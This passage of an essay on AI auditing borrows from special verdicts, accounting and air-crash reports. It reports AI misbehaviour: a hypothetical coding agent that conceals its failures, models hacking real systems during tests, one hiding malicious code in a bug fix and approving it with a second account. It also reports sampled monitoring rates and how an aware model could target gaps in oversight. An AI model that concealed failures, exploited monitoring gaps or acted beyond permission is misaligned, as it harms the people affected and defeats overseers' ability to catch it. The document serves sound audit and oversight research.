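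A finding's status is verified, attested or inferred. A verified finding is based on evidence the auditor examined directly, an attested finding is based on the developer's word, and an inferred finding goes beyond what anyone observed. If two readers find 6 concealed failures in the 300 sampled transcripts, the count is verified. The claim that the agent conceals failures in about 2% of all the pilot's transcripts is inferred, and with a sample this size the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

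Many answers rest partly on evidence the auditor has verified and partly on evidence taken on trust. Suppose the developer, rather than the insurer, had supplied the servers' records. The auditor could have matched the commands just as carefully, but the total of 48,200 would depend on the developer's honesty, so the answer should be labeled "attested". The label should follow the weakest piece of evidence that the answer requires. Otherwise auditors will be tempted to verify the easy half of a question and label the whole answer "verified".

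### How strong the evidence must be

The auditor also needs what lawyers call a standard of proof, a threshold for recording an answer rather than "not established". In most civil trials, the jury must find that a fact is more likely true than not, while a criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

The threshold can matter a good deal, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1963) shows. In August 1954, a railroad foreman named Gallick was working in Cleveland near a stagnant pool full of dead rats and pigeons. He stood by it for about half a minute, walked a few steps, and felt a bite above his left knee. The wound became infected, no doctor could fully explain why the infection spread, and surgeons eventually amputated both his legs. In a special verdict, the jury found that the pool was responsible for the bite.

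Nobody had seen where the insect came from, so this was an inferred finding. Witnesses had seen insects around the pool, and doctors testified that such pools attract them. An Ohio appeals court called this "a series of guesses and speculations", because the insect might have come from the nearby river or weeds on someone else's land. The Supreme Court disagreed about how much evidence the jury needed. Under the statute that protects injured railroad workers, the evidence only had to give the jury a reasonable basis for concluding that the railroad's negligence played some part in the injury.

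One threshold for a whole audit would work badly, partly because some answers are much easier to establish than their opposites. A single clear transcript establishes that the agent sometimes conceals failures, but no number of clean transcripts can establish that it never does. If the readers had found no concealed failures among the 300, the auditor could say only, with roughly 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 1%. Similarly, one record of a penalty for bad-looking reasoning is enough to answer "yes" to the training question, but answering "no" requires nearly complete training records.

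Some mistakes are also more serious than others. If the auditor wrongly records that the tested version matches the one in the pilot, every test result describes the wrong agent. An error of two points in the success rate would hardly matter. Demanding stronger evidence for the first answer seems sensible, but it brings a view about what matters into the fact-finding, which a special verdict is supposed to keep free of such views.

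The auditor can limit the damage by fixing each threshold before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice, known in science as pre-registration, in which an evaluator writes down the questions, measures and success criteria in advance. Attaching evidence to each finding also helps, because a reader who wants a stricter threshold can downgrade an answer to "not established" without redoing the audit.

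### Depending less on the developer's word

The four AI Assurance Levels in Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor could rely progressively less on what the developer says. The table's last column applies these levels to the question about training on reasoning, whose answer will often be an attested finding.

| Level | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor | Basis for the training answer |
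|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; use of the model from outside; the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | A signed statement |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs; interviews with staff | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | The statement, compared with sampled logs |
| 3, high | Years; all models, training data and relevant internal decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Records of all major training runs |
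| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | The same records, plus checks on the hardware that produced them |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit a million dollars or more. The upper levels could cost several million a year. They think a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on level 3 in a high-stakes case, and they designed level 4 with arms-control agreements in mind.

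The level measures confidence, not safety, so an auditor could reach a level 4 conclusion that a company's safeguards are terrible. But a reader who sees "level 3" on a cover may well mistake it for a grade for the developer.

Brundage and colleagues give one level to a whole audit. For a special verdict, it would be better to give each finding its own level, because a single audit can contain answers of very different quality. For example, the insurer's auditor might have complete server records for the logging question but only a signed statement about training, and an average level would not accurately describe either answer.

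They also think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This is reasonable, but the inference belongs in the safety judgment. If the developer refuses to show its training records, the auditor should record the refusal and answer "not established". Whoever makes the safety judgment can then assume the worst. Answering "yes, the developer penalised the reasoning" because of the refusal would record a suspicion as a fact.

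### Accountants who give no opinion

Accountants already offer a service much like a special verdict, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, the accountant performs them and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards accountants use in many countries, sets the rules in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020).

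In the IAASB's example, an accountant lists every contract worth more than $25,000 that a company signed in a year. For each one, the accountant checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for it and whether the company paid the amount in the contract. The report gives the result of each check and details of any exceptions. It leaves out whether the company's purchasing complied with its policies, even though that is what the client wants to know. Accountants do similar work on airline passenger numbers, lottery draws and greenhouse gas emissions.

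The standard defines findings as factual results that are "capable of being objectively verified", meaning that different accountants who follow the same procedures should get equivalent results. To make this possible, the IAASB warns against words such as "material" and "significant". It gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as an example of a bad procedure, because people differ about what is reasonable and may take "review" to mean more than it does.

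The treatment of spoken answers is also worth copying. When a procedure is to ask someone a question, the accountant may record the date, the person's name and job, and the exact question, and may request the answer in writing. The finding is then only that this person gave this answer. An AI auditor could word attested findings the same way: "On 2 April the developer's head of training stated that no such penalty was used."

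Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an accountant preparing an assurance report gathers evidence to express a conclusion that increases readers' confidence. For "reasonable assurance", the accountant gives an opinion on how the subject measures up against stated criteria. For "limited assurance", the accountant does less work and says only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for level 1, that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" of reliable help with novel cyberattacks, has much the same form as a limited assurance conclusion.

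Because accountants give no opinion, one report can serve a regulator, a funder and a creditor, even if all three have different standards. But nobody vouches for the list of procedures. The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose, while the accountant must state in the report that they make no representation about whether this is so, and that further procedures might have turned up other matters. Accountants must turn down the work if they know of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate, for instance because someone chose them to bias readers, but an accountant who merely fails to notice the bias can go ahead.

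The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020), a staff explanation of the latest revision, describes several ways readers misunderstand these reports. The most basic is to mistake the work for an audit or another form of assurance. The board replaced a sentence saying that the work was not "a reasonable or limited assurance engagement" with a plainer one because of concern that readers might not understand the phrase.

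The older standard used "factual findings", which might suggest that there are findings of some other kind. Some commenters on the draft feared that without "factual", readers would expect opinions. The board used "findings" alone and required accountants to explain the word in the report. Readers may also assume that the accountant is independent of the client, especially if the same accountant audits the client's accounts, but the standard doesn't require independence. Because readers may misinterpret a summary, any summary must come with a warning that it is no substitute for the full report.

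All of this evidence comes from consultation responses and the board's discussions, not from experiments on readers, so it doesn't show how common the mistakes are. But if an AI developer announced that an auditor "examined our model and reported 40 findings", most people might think the model had passed.

### Air accident reports

American air accident investigators separate facts from conclusions for a different reason. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) traces the practice to a fight over lawsuits. The Department of Commerce began investigating crashes in 1926 and at first published a few full reports that named the airlines. It stopped after the industry objected. Officials worried that lawyers would use the reports to bankrupt airlines, and that pilots would refuse to talk to investigators.

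In 1931, a plane crash killed Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach. The investigators issued conflicting explanations and had to retract them. In 1934, Congress required the department to publish the probable cause of every fatal crash and, as a compromise, barred the reports from evidence in court.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) now does this work, and the bar remains. Its literal wording covers every part of a report, but since the 1960s courts have generally let lawyers use the factual reports and excluded only the board's view of the probable cause. The current regulation, in the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, makes the same distinction. A "Board accident report" contains the probable cause and is inadmissible in a suit for damages. A "factual accident report" contains the results of the investigation, and the board does not object to its use.

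Under the Code of Federal Regulations, NTSB investigations do not determine anyone's liability, so the board's probable cause is not a ruling on who was to blame. A pilot's family and an aircraft manufacturer can therefore argue from the same facts about the wreckage without either having to overcome an official verdict. People who sue after a crash still try to use the probable cause. In one case that Rosa describes, the plaintiffs offered to rewrite their complaint so that it repeated the board's conclusions without naming the board. The judge refused, observing that the passive voice "may obscure who made the determination" but doesn't change where it came from. An AI audit could create the same problem if it reported that "safeguards were found to be effective" without saying who found this or by what standard.

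The separation depended on document formatting. Around 2017 the NTSB began to merge many of its factual and probable cause reports into a single "final report". In a 2018 helicopter case, *LeBlanc v. Panther Helicopters*, Rolls-Royce attached one of these to a court filing. The judge struck out the whole twelve-page document, although the probable cause was on page two and the ten pages after it were mostly factual.

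An AI audit faces no such rule of evidence, but if the findings and the safety judgment share a document, a reader who rejects the judgment may reject the findings too. Their order may also matter. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a FedEx cargo jet whose landing gear malfunctioned at Los Angeles in 2020 opens with a section headed "Analysis", so readers start with the investigators' interpretation. An auditor would do better to publish the findings first, as a separate document.

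### When a jury contradicts itself

The jury in the insect case was asked about two dozen questions. It found that the railroad had been negligent (Question 16), but also that the railroad had no reason to expect that the pool "would or might probably result in a mishap or an injury" (Question 20). These answers seemed incompatible because under the statute a railroad is negligent only if it could reasonably have foreseen some harm. The jurors wrote "Jury can't decide on this question" when asked whether Gallick had a reasonably safe place to work.

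The U.S. Supreme Court has held that judges must try to reconcile a jury's answers, if a fair reading allows it, before they order a new trial. In Gallick's case, the majority found two possible readings that reconciled the answers, so he kept his damages. The jurors may have meant that the railroad could foresee an insect bite but not that the bite would do any harm, since the trial judge had several times distinguished a bite from an injury. The railroad would still be liable on that reading, because someone who is responsible for a foreseeable bite must pay even for its unforeseeable consequences. Or the jurors may have meant only that nothing similar had happened at the pool before, which is too narrow a test of what the railroad should have foreseen.

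Justices Stewart and Goldberg dissented. They thought question 20 was perfectly clear, and that the majority could just as easily have reinterpreted question 16 and ruled for the railroad. They argued that the duty to reconcile answers came from cases in which the jury had also given a general verdict, which judges were trying to save. This jury had given only answers, and nothing in them showed which one was wrong. They wanted another jury to hear the case.

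The dissent is more persuasive as a guide for auditors. In 1963 nobody could ask the jurors what they had meant in a trial years earlier, and a new trial would have been a heavy burden on a man without legs, but an auditor can usually look again. People may also stop searching as soon as they find a reading that supports the result they want.

The jury's answers about the pool, the insects and what the railroad knew of them were consistent. The contradiction came from asking the jurors whether the railroad was negligent, a mixed question that requires applying the legal standard, and then asking separately about one part of that standard. An auditor who avoids mixed questions should get fewer contradictions of this kind.

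Judges have more explicit instructions for the general verdict with written questions. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions* has the same scheme as the federal Rule 49(b). If the answers agree with each other but not with the general verdict, the judge may enter judgment on the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge can't enter judgment and must either send the jury back or order a new trial.

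A new trial need not cover every issue. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, about a hoist that was allegedly badly designed, the jury left some questions about negligence unresolved. The Supreme Court thought the party that had appealed to it might deserve a new trial "at least as to these unresolved issues", and left the decision to the trial judge, who knew the evidence best.

### A repair procedure for audits

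An audit can borrow most of this. If the findings agree with each other but an overall statement contradicts them, the findings should win. An executive summary that describes the agent's work as "fully logged" has to change if the finding is 91%. If two findings contradict each other, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Mark both answers as disputed, so that nobody bases a safety judgment on either.
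2. Look for a reading on which both are true, and write down what evidence would show that reading to be wrong.
3. Get that evidence, and send both questions back to the people who answered them, without hinting at which answer anyone would prefer.
4. If the conflict remains, repeat the checks behind those two answers, preferably with different people.
5. If that fails too, record "not established" for whatever is still in doubt, and publish the conflict.

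A court can rarely take the last step, because it has to decide who wins the lawsuit. The auditor should also keep the original answers on file. Brundage and colleagues want a record of the developer's responses to draft findings, which matters here because a developer could otherwise remove an awkward contradiction by claiming to correct an error.

Suppose the insurer's auditor has answered "same" to the version question, finding that build 4.2, as tested from 2 to 20 March, had the same weights as the agent in the pilot on 31 March. The auditor has also answered "yes" to the training question, because the developer's records show a training run on build 4.2, dated 24 March, that penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned skipping a check. Both findings are labelled "verified". But training changes a model's weights, so if the pilot was using the result of that run, the two answers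 can't both be right.

The auditor marks both as disputed. To reconcile them, the developer suggests that 24 March may be only the date on which an employee filed the record, and that the run took place in February, before the tests. This is at least as plausible as the Supreme Court's theories about the insect bite. It is also easy to check against the training computers' own records, which show a six-hour run on 24 March, so the suggestion is wrong.

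The questions go back to the people who answered them. The auditor who compared the versions rereads the procedure entry and sees that the fingerprint for 31 March came from a folder where the developer keeps released versions, not from the system that ran the pilot. The auditor had relied on the developer's word that the two matched, so the finding should have said "attested". A second auditor takes fingerprints from a backup of the pilot system and finds that the weights are different.

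The developer had updated the pilot on 24 March and kept the name "build 4.2". The version answer therefore becomes "different: the weights changed on 24 March". The training answer splits in two because the records show no penalty on reasoning for the weights that the auditor tested, but do show one for the weights that the insurer's programmers have used since.

The repair also affects other findings. The success rate and the figure for awareness of tests are still true, but they describe an agent that the insurer no longer has. The 300 pilot transcripts come from both versions, so the auditor sorts them by date and finds 5 concealed failures among the 228 transcripts from before the update and 1 among the 72 from after it. The lower rate after the update is weak evidence of improvement, because with only 72 transcripts the new version's true rate could be anything from well under 1% to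 about 7%. The auditor will have to test the new weights before the insurer knows much about the agent it is considering giving to 900 programmers.

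## Combining uncertain answers and divided auditors

Suppose the cyclist who sued the driver has to prove both that the driver was careless and that this carelessness broke the cyclist's arm. The jurors think each is 60% likely. That is enough in a civil trial, so in a special verdict they answer yes to both questions, and the judge enters judgment for the cyclist. But if the two facts are independent, meaning that learning one is true wouldn't change the jurors' estimate of the other, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The cyclist therefore wins even though at least one of the two is probably false.

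Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pressed it in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), where he argued that courts don't reason with ordinary probabilities. A court could require the whole claim to be more likely than not, but each extra element would then raise the claimant's burden. A claimant would need about 71% on each of two independent elements, or 84% on each of four.

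A general verdict doesn't avoid the problem, since judges normally tell jurors to consider each element separately. But jurors who have to name a winner can at least ask whether the cyclist's whole story is believable. A judge who receives two yes answers can't do that, because the answers don't show the 60%.

### Six findings at once

The same arithmetic applies to the insurer's decision about the coding agent. Say the insurer's standard requires six favourable findings, and the auditor is 95% sure of each. If the findings are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 0.735, so there is more than one chance in four that at least one is wrong. If the auditor is only 90% sure of each, the probability that all six are true drops to 0.531. To be 95% sure of all six, the auditor would need to be more than 99% sure of each.

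Findings are seldom independent, and without independence the answer could fall anywhere in a wide range:

| Confidence in each of the six findings | All six true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The limits come from how much the mistakes overlap. Suppose each of the six findings is wrong in five out of a hundred audits. If no two mistakes occur in the same audit, 30 audits contain a mistake and 70 have none. If all the mistakes occur in the same five audits, 95 have none.

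Mistakes in the audit of the insurer's agent would probably occur together. The auditor took one fingerprint from the wrong folder, and as a result neither the success rate nor the figure for awareness of tests described the agent in use. Suppose the auditor is 95% sure of the version and, provided the version is right, 99% sure that each of the other five findings applies to the insurer's agent. All six then hold with probability 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.90. That is well above 0.735, but about half of the remaining doubt comes from a single fingerprint, so the auditor should probably use any spare time to check it again.

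Each finding should therefore also record the auditor's confidence in the answer and the other findings it depends on. Whoever makes the safety judgment can then do the multiplication, or at least see that it is needed. Without these entries, six answers marked "established" all look certain. The confidence figures will often be rough guesses, especially for attested findings, where they mostly reflect how far the auditor trusts the developer, but rough guesses are still better than implying 100% confidence.

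Some standards don't depend on every finding. If an insurer's standard has no logging requirement, a wrong finding about logging doesn't affect the insurer's judgment. The conjunction problem is worst for standards with many requirements, which are also the ones that look strictest.

### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards combine in the opposite way, because a developer needs only one of them to work. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three layers: the model's refusal, a program that blocks suspicious conversations, and a team that reviews whatever the program flags. Each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail one time in a thousand.

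If three layers each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. A shared cause can raise that rate to one in ten if whatever defeats one layer always defeats the other two. Even a rare shared cause can account for most of the combined failures. If something disables all three layers one time in a hundred, and they otherwise fail independently, the combined failure rate is about one in 93. Each layer would still fail one time in ten when tested alone, so an auditor who tested them separately would not detect the shared cause.

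Compared with independent failures, clustered failures make it more likely that every finding on a list is correct, but also that every safeguard in a stack fails at once. An auditor who assumes independence everywhere will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about the findings and too optimistic about the safeguards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered a shared cause of this kind in 2026. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. It normally runs classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests about biology, but a setting had switched them off for all of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting switched off the classifiers' log of suspicious conversations, so blocking requests and reviewing them afterwards were not independent safeguards. A security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk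 Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people.

Anthropic later had a newer model search the conversations it had kept. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate testing, and none showed worrying misuse. The company still concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That seems right, because one hidden shared cause is evidence about how well the company knows its own safeguards, as well as about the classifiers.

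### How Anthropic adds up misalignment risk

The account of this failure comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers events up to 15 July. Its section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" is one of the most explicit attempts by any developer to combine separate claims into an overall judgment. The section addresses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might use it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately underperforming in safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. The main subjects are Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

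Anthropic treats the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It divides the main part of this risk into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is a product of three terms:

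chance that it occurs × harm to expect if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

Adding the three products gives the total. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, accepts the formula as an accounting identity, true whatever the facts are, but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic mostly fills them in with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", and defends them with eight claims:

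| Claim | What Anthropic argues | How it depends on Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | |
| 2 | Known misalignment will probably do little catastrophic harm | Worse misalignment could be hidden behind the known kind |
| 3 | Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A clean record counts only if tests would have exposed a problem |
| 4 | Unknown context-dependent misalignment will probably do little harm | As for Claim 3, with less confidence |
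| 5 | Safeguards will probably stop harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitors have to catch at least one attempt |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment | Nobody can respond to something undetected |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the threats well enough | Little direct dependence |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Little direct dependence |

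Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to deliberately evade oversight, for instance by planning something harmful without any sign of it in its written reasoning. Claims 2 to 6 all depend to some degree on models lacking these capabilities. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and its list of limitations begins with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

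Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment is 1%, and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. If it is false, a clean record is much less reassuring, so the chance of such misalignment is 10%, and safeguards would miss 80% of the harm.

Averaging the two terms separately understates the risk because the high values occur together. The chance of misalignment averages 1.9% and the share missed averages 17%, which multiply to about 0.3%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging. This gives (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.9%, nearly three times as much. About nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. With these numbers, a safety team that halved its doubt about Claim 1 would cut the risk by about 44%, while eliminating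 all the risk in the case where Claim 1 is true would cut it by only about a tenth.

The evidence for Claim 1 is that models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at picking rare moments to misbehave. Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test. The written reasoning may also be less trustworthy than it was. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the models' private reasoning repeatedly leaked into the scoring process during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the scorer. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate of leakage, 5.1% in the affected batches, and was also noticeably better at concealing bad behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. A comparison of a few models can't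 show that the leakage caused this skill, but the pattern gives some reason to doubt Claim 1, which most of the other claims rest on.

Claim 5 depends on Anthropic's argument that a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, so the monitors would probably catch it at least once. If monitors read a random quarter of an agent's risky actions, they will see at least one of ten attempts 94% of the time. *Reading It For The Cybers* reports that monitors read 25% of potentially damaging actions in the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At 0.2%, they would see at least one of a hundred attempts only 18% of the time, and they would still have to recognise it as harmful.

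Both figures depend on the assumption that a model doesn't know where the gaps in monitoring are. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of them. A model that did so would make all its attempts there, so a hundred would be no easier to catch than one.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk as very low in its February *Risk Report* (2026), in a section then called "Sabotage". In an April update, it kept the rating but said the risk was higher than for earlier models, after seeing a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. It raised the rating to low in August. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

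On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests, and in August it found a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four took place in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

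As evidence about containment, these are closer to one failure than four. The error may also have weakened another layer of protection, the model's own restraint, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. By design, the tests also ran without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but adds that Claude should still behave well when other layers fail.

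A separate incident is harder to blame on a wrong setting, because the UK's AI Security Institute gave the models internet access on purpose. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its August rating.

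Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the new rating of "low" because it was less certain than before, even though the claims in its written argument probably still supported "very low". If the claims are the findings and the rating is the safety judgment, the judgment changed while the findings stayed roughly the same.

A cautious judge of safety could reasonably do this. Two estimates of the same risk can have the same midpoint while one has a much greater chance of being badly wrong, and the standard can penalise that. But the reason for the extra doubt should appear among the findings, where others can check it. One possible reason is that Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. The company found them only while gathering material for METR. This bears directly on Claim 5, which assumes that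 Anthropic would notice a problem.

Mowshowitz argues that the overall risk could never have been "very low" if the words mean the same thing throughout, because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic might reply that "very low" described only misalignment that arises naturally. But Mowshowitz doubts that the labels have strict definitions, and without them nobody can settle the argument. Anyone can spot this sort of problem from the written claims, without access to a model. METR's outside reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the text when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

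### Three auditors and two questions

So far each answer has come from one auditor or one company. The members of a consortium could easily disagree, and then somebody has to combine their answers as well as the findings.

Suppose the insurer hires three auditors to test the updated agent. Its standard has two premises. The agent must conceal fewer than 3% of its failures, and the security log must capture at least 95% of its commands. The agent passes only if both are true. The auditors read the same definitions and reach different answers, perhaps because they sampled different transcripts and handled the slow clocks differently:

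| | Conceals under 3% of failures? | At least 95% of commands logged? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor B | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of auditors accepts each premise, and under the standard, an agent that meets both should pass. But a majority also thinks the agent should fail, even though each auditor's row is logically consistent.

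Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed it in *Unpacking the Court* (1986) and *The One and the Many* (1993), because appeal courts with several judges can face it. The judges can vote on each issue and apply the law to the answers, or they can vote directly on who should win.

The US Supreme Court faced the choice in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case that depended on a confession. Five of the nine justices thought the confession was coerced. Five thought admitting a coerced confession could be a harmless error, and five thought it was not harmless in this case. Together, those answers required a new trial, although only four justices held views that would lead to one. Justice Kennedy thought the confession was not coerced, so by his own reasoning the conviction should have stood. He accepted the majority's answer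 on coercion anyway and supplied the fifth vote for a new trial.

Kornhauser and Sager didn't think either method was always right. Voting on issues gives lower courts a coherent set of reasons to follow, while voting on outcomes respects each judge's view of who should win. They proposed that judges who notice the paradox discuss which method suits the case and then vote on which to use.

When a panel of auditors returns a special verdict, it votes on the premises. The panel settles each finding, and someone then applies the standard to those findings. If the panel votes only on whether the agent is safe, as in a general verdict, it is voting on the conclusion. The same auditors, given the same evidence, would pass the insurer's agent under one format and fail it under the other.

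### Why a better voting rule won't fix this

It is tempting to look for a cleverer way of counting. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no method of counting can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands:

- It works for any combination of answers that the auditors might give, as long as each auditor is consistent.
- It gives every auditor the same weight.
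- It treats every question alike, so the group's answer to a question depends only on the auditors' answers to that question, by the same rule each time.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group answers, including whatever follows logically from them.

The insurer's table is enough to prove the theorem for three auditors. Equal weight and equal treatment mean only the number of supporters can matter. Suppose two supporters are enough for the group to accept a statement. The group then accepts both premises, so it must accept that the agent meets the standard. But two auditors say the agent does not meet it, so the group must accept that too, which is a contradiction.

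Now suppose two supporters are not enough. The statement that the agent falls short of the standard has only two supporters, so the group rejects it and, by completeness, must accept that the agent meets the standard. But each premise also has only two supporters, so the group must reject both. The group therefore holds that the agent meets a standard whose two requirements are both unmet. No other case remains. List and Pettit's general proof covers larger groups.

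Under the theorem, a panel must choose which demand to give up. If it votes on the premises, it gives up equal treatment, because the auditors' own views on whether the agent should pass no longer count. If it votes only on the conclusion, it gives up a complete set of answers, because it decides whether the agent passes but makes no findings about the log.

An audit can also leave some questions open, which courts mostly cannot do. If the panel records an answer only when all three auditors agree, both premises in the table become "not established". The result is consistent, but a panel that often disagrees won't establish very much.

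### What the vote does to a regulator

A regulator will want to know how often each method passes a model that shouldn't pass. We can calculate this for three auditors who work independently, each with a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise.

A majority is right about a premise if all three auditors are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. If both premises are true, voting on the premises passes the model when the majority is right about both, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615.

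When the auditors vote on the conclusion, each one passes the model only if they accept both premises. If both premises are true, an auditor accepts both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three auditors pass the model is then 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.485.

If exactly one premise is false, the model should fail. If three auditors vote on each premise separately, they wrongly pass it when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. If they vote only on whether the model passes, they wrongly pass it when at least two of them judge both premises true. Each auditor does so with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so at least two of three do with probability 0.21³ + 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 = 0.114.

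| Method | Passes if both premises are true | Passes if exactly one is false | Passes if both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Three vote on the premises | 0.615 | 0.169 | 0.047 |
| Three vote on the conclusion | 0.485 | 0.114 | 0.023 |
| Three must agree on every premise | 0.118 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Voting on the conclusion is always at least as cautious as voting on the premises. If two auditors each accept both premises, each premise has at least two supporters, so any model that passes a vote on the conclusion also passes a vote on the premises. The methods disagree only when one auditor accepts both premises and the other two each reject a different one, as in the insurer's table. That happens about 13% of the time when both premises are true, and 5.6% when exactly one is false.

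For a cautious regulator, this counts against using the special verdict to reach decisions. If good models and models with one false premise are equally common, deciding by the auditors' conclusions instead of their findings on the premises prevents some wrong passes but wrongly fails more than twice as many good models. The switch is then worthwhile if a wrong pass is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong failure, and someone worried about a catastrophe would put the ratio far higher. But if nine models in ten are good, a wrong pass has to be more than 21 times as bad, and a regulator might hesitate.

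The regulator can be more cautious and still keep separate findings by requiring unanimity on each premise. This cuts wrong passes to under 1%, but it also fails most good models. More accurate auditors would reduce both kinds of error. If each auditor were right 80% of the time instead of 70%, voting on the premises would pass 80% of good models and wrongly pass 9% of those with one false premise. Both figures are better than those from the original panel's vote on the conclusion. A regulator with money to spend should probably spend it on better evidence before refining the voting rule.

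The panel should also publish every auditor's answer to every question, not just the majority's. A regulator can then apply any of these methods to the same answers and see when the choice of method decides the result. If the panel published only the majority answers, the insurer would see two yeses and would not learn that two of its three auditors would have failed the agent.

These figures all assume that the auditors make mistakes independently, which is optimistic when they read the same developer's records, use the same tests and may have worked together before. If three auditors always make the same mistakes, the panel does no better than one auditor, whichever voting method it uses. It passes 49% of good models and 21% of those with one false premise, and its unanimous answers make it look far more reliable than it is.

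## Drawing the safety judgment from the answers

A judge applies a legal rule to the answers in a special verdict. An insurer with six answers about a coding agent has no such rule, so it must choose how to get from those answers to a decision about its nine hundred programmers.

The body responsible for the safety judgment could set a threshold in advance and check whether the answers meet it. It could ask for a safety case, which is a written argument that the agent is safe enough for its intended use. Or it could have a named person weigh the answers and publish the reasons for their judgment.

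### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose the insurer decided in February that at least 95% of the agent's commands must reach the security log. The finding for March is 91%, so the agent fails. Anyone who has the threshold and the finding can check the decision, and a manager who likes the agent can't lower the threshold after seeing the result.

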